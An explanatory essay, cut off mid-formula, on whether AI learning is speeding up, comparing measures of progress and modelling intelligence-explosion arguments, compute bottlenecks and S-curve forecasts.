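# Whether AI learning is speeding up, and how quickly it will match human skills

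## What it means for AI to learn faster

Today's AI systems gain their skills through training. A developer runs a very large number of examples through a neural network, and software gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its answers. These systems overtook people at recognising images and speech, later passed business school exams, and now repair software. Many forecasters sum up this record by saying that AI learns faster with each generation. Some also expect AI to match the remaining skills of human experts at shorter and shorter intervals.

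Even if AI is learning faster, that does not establish how quickly it will match human skills. "Learning faster" is also vague, because the speed at which AI gains skill can be measured per year, per unit of computation or per unit of experience. Researchers have figures for all three, some much better than others, and the figures don't necessarily agree.

### Four measures of learning speed

The measure most often reported in the news is the calendar time between a test's launch and AI systems reaching human-level scores on it. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two cases. In SWE-bench, a model receives the code and a bug report from a real open-source project and has to write a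 fix that passes the project's own tests. Models went from low single-digit scores to saturation in two years. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models managed this roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

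The calendar time between a test's launch and its saturation is easy to understand but hard to interpret. Two years may mean that the systems improved quickly, that developers spent a great deal of money, or that the test was only a little harder than what models could already do. A human-level score also doesn't guarantee a useful skill. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

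A second way to measure learning speed uses computation instead of money. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how little of it a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard bodies of text, covering 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, a developer would need an eighth of the original compute after two years, but the interval allows for anything from less than a third to about a twenty-eighth. The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that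 the gains are much smaller for small models.

A developer who doubles the budget for chips and changes nothing else will get a better model without improving algorithmic efficiency.

Sample efficiency is how few examples, or how little practice, a system needs to learn a task. It is probably closest to what people mean when they call a colleague a fast learner, but it is also the measure with the least data. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), a TIME article, compares the Perceptron Mark I of 1957 with Meta's language model LLaMA. The Perceptron learned from six data points to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, while LLaMA, by Henshall's count, learned from around a billion. This more than 160-million-fold increase doesn't measure a change in the ability to learn, because the two systems learned entirely different things and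 a "data point" is a card in one case and a piece of text in the other. A proper measurement would hold the task fixed and count the examples each system needs.

The closest measure of how well AI models learn from few attempts, tracked over several years, is indirect. The research organisation Epoch AI follows WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A model that makes good use of few attempts should therefore do well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that WeirdML scores rose at a steady rate. The benchmark does not measure continual learning, which is a deployed system's lasting gain in skill from its own experience, without a new training run by its developer.

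The remaining measure is how much a general capability score rises each year. Researchers most often cite the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. They differ from the older type because developers trained them with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward and works most easily where a computer can check the answer.

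Another general score, the time horizon, has a more tangible unit. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures it mainly on software work. The estimate depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which later models have overtaken, was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

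These measures don't always move together. Algorithmic efficiency improves when reaching a given score takes less compute, but the best models are trained with more compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. At that rate, compute grows 25-fold in two years. That increase alone could be enough for models to beat a benchmark within those two years, without any better algorithms, and anyone looking only at the dates would report rapid learning.

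Progress measured by compute can also differ from progress measured by the number of examples needed. Henshall cites an Epoch finding that more than three quarters of past algorithmic progress made up for shortfalls in compute. Most of that progress let developers get the same result from fewer operations rather than from fewer examples. In the WeirdML comparison, progress on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but progress in scores under the five-attempt limit did not, even across the same generations of models. Epoch AI warns that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change of pace. Still, any claim that AI "learns faster" since 2024 needs to specify the measure.

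### Acceleration and the choice of scale

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of improvement itself, on a stated scale. The last four words cause most of the trouble.

Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. After t months it is 2^(t/7) hours, which gives two hours at month 7, four at month 14 and eight at month 21. Measured in hours, progress accelerates, because the first seven months add one hour, the next seven add two and the next seven add four. Measured by the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, which is t/7, progress is steady at one doubling every seven months. Two people can therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether progress is speeding up, because a steady exponential curves upward on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

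Researchers who study time horizons generally use a logarithmic axis, on which acceleration would mean that the doubling time shrinks, say from seven months to six and then to five. Many expect this to happen eventually. One reason, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the planning and error-correction skills that let a system complete a task of several weeks should also let it complete one of several months.

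Computer hardware offers a precedent for this pattern, at least on one reading of the record. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic axis. He expected a straight line but got an upward curve, which is acceleration even by the stricter standard. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) reports that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

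A linear trend, y = a + bt, adds the same amount every year. In an exponential trend, y = a + b·e^(ct), the yearly gain grows by a constant factor. A hyperbolic trend, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), rises without limit as the date t₀ approaches, which some writers call a singularity. Epoch AI fitted eight such curves to each of its measures and compared how well they predicted later data. The time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential fit to it would mean that hours were growing faster than exponentially, with the exponent itself growing exponentially.

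Learning faster can also mean either that the rate of progress rose once or that it keeps rising. The ECI frontier's rate of advance more than doubled, from about 6 points a year to about 14, but Epoch AI describes the advance since September 2024 as linear. By that description, AI progress on this scale has accelerated but is no longer accelerating.

Every such comparison also needs a baseline. METR concluded in November 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the speedup would be a return to normal.

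Even with logarithms, no one knows how to translate any of these scales into "how good" an AI is. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but it was the length of the tasks that doubled. A translator who can handle a book twice as long is not obviously twice as good. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) points out that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, whereas no existing measure of AI capability has that property. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in skill, or the reverse. The ECI trend is therefore straight when measured in ECI points, but stretching the upper part of that axis would bend the line upward without changing any model's rank.

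The measurements still have value. A constant scale shows when a trend breaks, and a break that appears on several scales at once is harder to dismiss, unless the scales share a flaw. But a claim that AI learning is accelerating has to specify a scale before anyone can check it.

### A worked example

Even if careful measurements show that AI is learning faster, we can't tell from them alone how soon it will match the next human skill, because that skill may be harder to learn. The following example is our own, and its numbers are invented.

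If human skills are listed in the order in which AI matches them, the time before AI matches the next skill equals that skill's difficulty divided by AI's learning speed. If difficulty grows by a factor d from one skill to the next and speed grows by a factor s, each interval is d/s times the one before it. After an interval of 24 months, the next would be 19.2 months if speed grows by half per skill and difficulty by a fifth, or 30 months if those figures are swapped.

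| Interval in months | d = 1.2, s = 1.5 (d/s = 0.8) | d = 1.5, s = 1.2 (d/s = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| First skill | 24 | 24 |
| Second skill | 19.2 | 30 |
| Third skill | 15.4 | 37.5 |
| Fourth skill | 12.3 | 46.9 |
| Fifth skill | 9.8 | 58.6 |
| Total for five skills | 80.7 | 197.0 |

With a ratio of 0.8, each interval is a fifth shorter than the last, and the total never exceeds 24/(1 − 0.8) = 120 months, however many skills remain. Taken literally, this would mean that AI matches every skill on an endless list within ten years. With a ratio of 1.25, each interval is a quarter longer than the last, and the total grows without limit as more skills are added.

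In the second case, AI learns 20% faster after each skill, yet it keeps falling further behind the schedule that a reader of the headlines would expect. The dispute is over whether learning speed grows faster than the difficulty of the skills, so evidence about speed alone cannot settle it.

The total is also very sensitive to the ratio. It is 20 years at 0.9 and 40 years at 0.95, and at 1 the intervals stay at 24 months forever. A forecaster who misjudges d/s by a tenth may be wrong by a decade or more.

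The example makes the strong assumption that AI learns faster with each skill it matches. Suppose instead that its learning speed doubles every 12 months because developers spend more and find better methods, regardless of which skills AI has learned. If each skill is still 1.5 times as hard as the last, the time between matching one skill and the next settles at about seven months (12 × log₂ 1.5). The pace becomes steady because speed and difficulty both grow exponentially. For the intervals to shrink towards zero, either difficulty must grow more slowly than exponentially or learning speed must rise as AI matches more skills.

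Real intervals could not shrink to nothing, because training takes time and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Nobody has a unit for comparing the difficulty of, say, surgery and contract law, so nobody can look up values for d and s. They are useful for seeing what a forecast assumes.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and wrote that all later machines would come from ultraintelligent designers. A milder version, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, is now called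 a research feedback loop. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, according to a quotation in Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned online record of failed forecasts.

Good's argument establishes that a loop could exist, but not how strong it would be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later started from the same passage and recast the issue as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence results from using intelligence to make more of it. In the worked example, the question is how large s is once AI does the research, and whether d cancels the gain.

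Kurzweil widened the claim from thinking machines to technology as a whole. People use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which adds a second round of growth. When one method runs out, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. His essay *Reinventing humanity* said the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount again in the next seven. These are the shrinking intervals in the table's left-hand column, with a ratio of one half. The measure is weak because counting "years of progress" across all of technology requires someone to decide which inventions are equally large steps,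 and the shape of the curve depends on those choices.

Henshall's August 2023 article in TIME used better data than earlier versions of the argument and drew a more modest conclusion. It based its case on growth in compute and data and improvements in algorithms, all of which researchers could track. Training the Perceptron took around 700,000 operations, while training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion, about 30 quintillion times as many. The volume of training data had also grown enormously. According to an Epoch estimate quoted in the article, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the available compute every nine months, close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues later found for language models. Most people in the field did not expect progress to slow down soon, since developers had every reason to keep adding compute and data and improving algorithms.

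Henshall also reported what might slow the trend. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, expected spending on compute to rise until additional compute improved performance only slightly. After that, compute would grow only because chips were getting cheaper. Epoch researchers had predicted that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a chance of about 10% that a lack of data would interrupt the scaling, and Sevilla expected developers to find ways around the shortage.

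Three years later, the prediction in the article's title has held up well. Training compute for frontier models has stayed on its fast growth trend, and the best ECI score was still rising by 14 points a year in November 2026. But the prediction that progress is unlikely to slow down doesn't imply that it will speed up. Inputs that grow by a constant factor every year make a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and Henshall's three trends are as consistent with a steady pace as with an accelerating one. The conclusion that AI will match human skills at ever-shorter intervals also requires either Good's loop or an assumption that the remaining skills are not much harder than those AI has already matched.

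People who accept most of these figures still draw different conclusions from them. On the compounding view, the feedback loop is already running, so each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Supporters cite METR's finding at Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises as two years of historical progress in one. On the one-off view, stated by the forum commenter Popst, developers are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base, and the burst will pass. On the steady view, growing inputs and growing difficulty roughly offset each other, and capability rises at a fast but constant rate. On the slowdown view, money, chips, data or ideas will run short before AI matches most expert skills. On the mismeasurement view, which Lewis argues most strongly, benchmark scores and indices cannot support any of these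 claims about rates, because no one has shown that equal increases on them represent equal gains in skill.

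## The case that faster learning compounds

Supporters of the compounding view rely on three mechanisms. AI may do a growing share of the research that produces better AI. General knowledge may make each new skill easier to learn. And copies of one model may learn in parallel and pool the results. Any one of these could be real without the other two, and so far only the first has a theory precise enough for a test to refute.

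### AI that does AI research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen once AI could do every task of a remote researcher at a leading AI company. They hold the amount of hardware fixed, because sceptics usually expect chip-making to limit how fast AI improves. That leaves software, which here means everything except the chips: the structure of the network, the training method, the data, and the added programs that let a model use tools or work through a long job in steps.

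The immediate effect of AI that can do AI research would be a jump in the number of researchers. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips that trained it could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and guess that this workforce might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The jump could come late, since the first such AI may need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. It could also happen only once, and the compounding argument is about whether progress keeps speeding up afterwards.

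They illustrate it with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce doubles each time. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waits are 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and their total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow. Each wait is d/s times the previous one, as in the earlier worked example, where the workforce grows by a factor s (here 2) and the research gets harder by a factor d (here 3 or 1.5).

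The general version uses a growth law from the economics of innovation, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software among other things. Let S be the quality of the software and R the research effort. Then

growth rate of S = θ · R^λ · S^(−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many workers. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, while a lower value means that people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the software is twice as good.

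If AI does the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with each doubling of S only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, which is steady exponential growth.

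If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month.

| Days for each doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 300 | 73 |

At r = 3, the formula allows any number of doublings within about 81 days, which is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. Eth and Davidson expect it to reach zero when software hits the physical limit for a given amount of hardware. Progress could also fizzle and still be very fast. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They roughly guess that the best AI systems now improve by a comparable amount each year from better software,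 better chips and higher spending combined.

### How large is r?

We can't observe r for AI researchers that don't exist yet, so we estimate it from human researchers. If the efficiency of some kind of software doubled twice while the cumulative effort behind it doubled once, r was 2. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI. The figure for language models is a later estimate by Ho and Whitfill, which Tadepalli (2026) lists beside his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

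| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |

Most of these are above 1, and Eth and Davidson give two reasons to raise them. Gains from fine-tuning and added tools multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, and counting those might add another factor of two. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. They roughly halve this, to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and their scenario holds it fixed. With r in that range, they put the chance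 of a self-sustaining acceleration at between 30% and 60%, provided that hardware stays fixed and society does nothing to slow it.

All of these adjustments are judgements, and the conclusion depends on them. Applying the halving but not the two increases to the image-recognition figure gives an r of 0.7.

The estimates of r are also shaky. Because r is roughly the growth in output divided by the growth in research effort, it depends on whose effort counts. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess programs, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group often grows much faster, which makes r smaller. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general comes from dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. If the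 number of relevant researchers had grown by 14% a year, r would be 2. Erdil and colleagues also found that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

### What could stop the loop

The most serious objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson add that plentiful AI labour could find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early, or switch to methods that need little compute, such as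 prompting.

Whether these replies work depends on how well thinking can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, adding more of one soon achieves nothing without more of the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add σ to the growth law and find that the condition for explosive growth depends heavily on its value. When σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. When σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AIs take part, and growth can only explode if each advance makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

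Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily chips and staff replace each other, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they looked at how each company changed its mix of chips and staff in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that chips and staff replace each other easily. They then assumed that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones. Progress then depends on how many of these experiments a company can run, and each one has been getting more expensive. Under this assumption σ was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

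This second version also weakens two of the replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the developer train a more advanced leading model on the same chips, so the number of experiments at that level stays the same. Extrapolating from models a thousand times smaller multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand, but only once. The loop would continue only if AI researchers got steadily better at learning from small experiments. That seems possible to us, though no one has shown it.

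The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate based on near-frontier experiments badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of such experiments never changed.

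A second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that AI developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The growth law already includes this effect, as β, so the objection succeeds only if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. That apparently did not happen in computer hardware, where Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though he and Eth think both estimates may be somewhat too high.

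Eth and Davidson see no reason why the physical limit should lie just above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and working age, while developers were already training the largest models with close to 10^26. If a brain can learn to do a job with about a hundredth of the computation, software should still have a lot of room to improve.

Slow tasks may also hold up fast ones, a problem economists call the Baumol effect. If AI writes code instantly but people still have to choose the research questions, choosing questions soon takes up nearly all the time. The simple growth law leaves this out because it treats all research work as interchangeable, so that any worker can do it. As Tadepalli remarks, the law implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT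 models.

His own model splits research into many tasks and AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. While people still have to do a share h of the tasks, total research can't exceed h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce alone, where σ now describes how well one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human output when people do half the tasks and about 370 times when they do a tenth. If tasks can't replace each other at all, those ceilings fall to 2 and 10 times. Efficiency gains alone can't raise the ceiling, and capability gains alone only spread the same compute over more tasks, so a self-sustaining acceleration needs the returns on both to exceed 1.

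For efficiency, Tadepalli compares a gain of about 2.5-fold a year with research staff that grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, he gets a return of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability, because it only reflects how widely the published inputs differ. A sturdier result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

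The capability figure is probably too high. Tadepalli treats every research task shorter than the time horizon at a 50% success rate as automated. He takes the spread of task lengths from 96 of METR's test tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Real research may contain many more long or ill-defined tasks than a test suite does. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu. Adding that constraint could only lower the 49%.

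Training time is a smaller obstacle. A large model can take months to train, but Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, so that new generations arrive faster. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, the limit is twenty months. But gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the models, so training time still delays the acceleration and could prevent it if r is only slightly above 1.

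### General knowledge and the next skill

While the research loop speeds up learning, general knowledge would make the next skill less difficult to learn, which lowers d in the earlier example. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. According to the online essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-2, the previous model, had learned common language tasks such as summarising, while GPT-3 learned to follow directions and to pick up new tasks from a few examples. The larger network knew more and was also better at learning, which surprised most people, including the essayist.

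The boldest version of the claim comes from a commenter called Daniel, in the discussion under Steinhardt's essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). He predicts that once a model can work reliably for the equivalent of a day on many kinds of task, its skills will transfer so well that it will very quickly learn to work for weeks, months and years. This extends Todd's point that a model would have to learn planning and error correction only once.

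But a saving of this kind need not compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert skill takes 100 hours of practice and that 80 of them go into abilities that every expert job requires. Each skill after the first then takes 20 hours. This saving is large, but it happens once, so the tenth skill takes as long as the second. The intervals would keep shrinking only if the 20 hours shrank too, either because the model was getting better at learning in general or because the remaining skills overlapped more and more with those it already had. There is little measured evidence of how much skill carries over from one field to another.

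### Copies that learn in parallel

Copies of an AI model start out with identical internal numbers, so a developer can collect the adjustments each copy makes from its own experience, average them, and apply the result to every copy. A surgeon who masters a technique, by contrast, has to teach it to every colleague. Steinhardt credits this argument to the AI researcher Geoff Hinton and uses it to estimate that a model of 2030 could gain 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in one day.

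He reaches the number in two ways. First, he projects that the computation used to train such a model would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If training takes no more than 1.2 years, the developer must own enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at once. Second, he extrapolates from ChatGPT's use in January 2023, when it had about 13 million active users a day. At a few minutes per user, that came to roughly 50,000 person-days of text every day. Twenty times as many users would bring that to a million.

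The arithmetic is correct. A million days is about 2,740 years, so 2,500 is a cautious rounding, and 1.5 million copies would give over 4,000 years a day. The inputs are much less certain. Steinhardt's middle range for the 1.8 million years runs from 400,000 to 10 million, which by the same calculation gives about 900 to 23,000 years of learning a day. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a forum post on the essay, treats parallel learning as basically the speed of one copy multiplied by the number of copies. On that reading, parallel learning grows as fast as computing power and efficiency allow, and it compounds only if what the copies learn helps to pay for more copies or make them more efficient.

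The 2,500 years also measure experience, not skill. A million copies answering similar questions on the same day will encounter much the same data. Steinhardt argues that pooling their experience should lose little, since developers already train on batches of millions of items, but that argument applies only where data is plentiful. He also names the cost of experiments as a limit, and expects physical skills to come more slowly than digital ones because data from the physical world is much more expensive to collect. Parallel learning should therefore help most with skills that millions of people practise on a computer, and least where feedback takes years or involves a patient.

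### What the argument predicts

Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up as AI takes over most research tasks, before it can do all of them. If they are right, the effect should appear in data well before full automation. The most direct sign would be software improving faster than research effort grows, after accounting for growth in computing power. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, more than all his other inputs combined.

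In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express the condition as a threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They tentatively calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out, and they think this figure has been rising. The threshold is demanding because the gains compound over the 14 points that the best score now rises in a year. At 15% a point, research would become seven times as productive over that year, compared with a little over three times at 9%.

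They also list figures that AI companies could publish without revealing much. These include how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, how research spending is split between staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would replace the single ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to rely on.

Even a loop that passes the test might not speed up progress in other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most of the economy uses. If only the narrow capabilities speed up their own improvement, AI could get better at AI research at an accelerating rate while its progress in law or nursing continued at the old pace. AI would match other human skills at shorter and shorter intervals only if better research methods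 also made it better at those skills.

The other two mechanisms can also be tested. If general knowledge compounds, each generation of models should need fewer examples than the last to learn an unfamiliar skill of the same difficulty, and the number should keep falling instead of levelling off after one large drop. If pooled experience matters, models should improve between training runs, and improve fastest at the jobs users bring them most often.

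## The case that progress will stay steady or slow down

Critics of the compounding view accept that AI has improved very fast, but they think much of the improvement came from sources that run out, or that AI will need separate training for each profession. If either is true, the time AI takes to match the next human skill might stop shrinking.

### A burst from a new method

Before the first reasoning models, developers spent almost all their training compute on teaching models to predict the next word. They used so little reinforcement learning that they could greatly increase it at little extra cost. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had scaled it up by a factor of about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training.

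Developers cannot repeat the million-fold increase in reinforcement learning at the same price. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, using ten times as much of it multiplies the total cost by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, developers need about 16 months to afford one tenfold increase, and the million-fold increase consisted of six. On the one-off view, the burst should therefore fade.

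Other recent gains may have been one-offs too. Developers have reportedly spent billions of dollars on data written by experts, such as mathematical proofs with every step set out. Replacing ordinary web text with such data can improve a model a lot, but a developer can make the switch only once. Letting a model think for longer also raises its scores, but adds computing costs to every task. But longer thinking doesn't explain all of the improvement. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about ten minutes however much text it produced, while GPT-5 got past two hours.

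The timing of the speedup also favours the view that it was a one-off. Progress at the ECI frontier sped up in 2024, probably more than a year before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. AI's contributions to research are therefore an unlikely cause, but a new training method could easily have produced the speedup.

But if the burst was going to fade, it should have shown some sign of that by now. By Ord's estimate the cheap phase ended in October 2025, yet the best ECI score was still rising as fast as before in November 2026. Anthropic's roughly twofold speedup is also evidence against a fade. According to The Indian Express, METR gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit a pattern of a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, although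 the blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read that way.

Supporters of the compounding view reply that AI may now be helping to find the next method before gains from the last one run out. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speedup by October 2026 to AI, but outsiders can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speedup. Progress in the year after Ord's estimate is evidence against a fading burst, but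 it doesn't show whether people or AI systems caused the speedup.

### Why stacked S-curves look exponential

When one method fades, progress can continue if another takes over. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this idea into a model of METR's time horizons. They used the logistic curve, a standard S-shape:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This curve grows exponentially far to the left. It climbs fastest at the turning point, x = 0, where it has reached half its ceiling, and then it flattens.

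They first fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also tried an S-curve but found a turning point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues then built a second model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the quality of the base model, meaning everything except its training in reasoning, and r is the quality of its reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The two parts multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

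A product of several components can look exponential even as the components flatten one by one. If three components each double every year, their product grows eightfold a year, so it doubles every four months. When the first component flattens, the product doubles every six months. When the second flattens, it doubles every twelve months, and when the third flattens, growth stops. Growth is exponential in each stretch before that, and someone with only a few noisy data points could easily miss the change from one stretch to the next.

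Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for k S-curves whose turning points are a distance α apart. Between the first turning point and the last, the product is roughly

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

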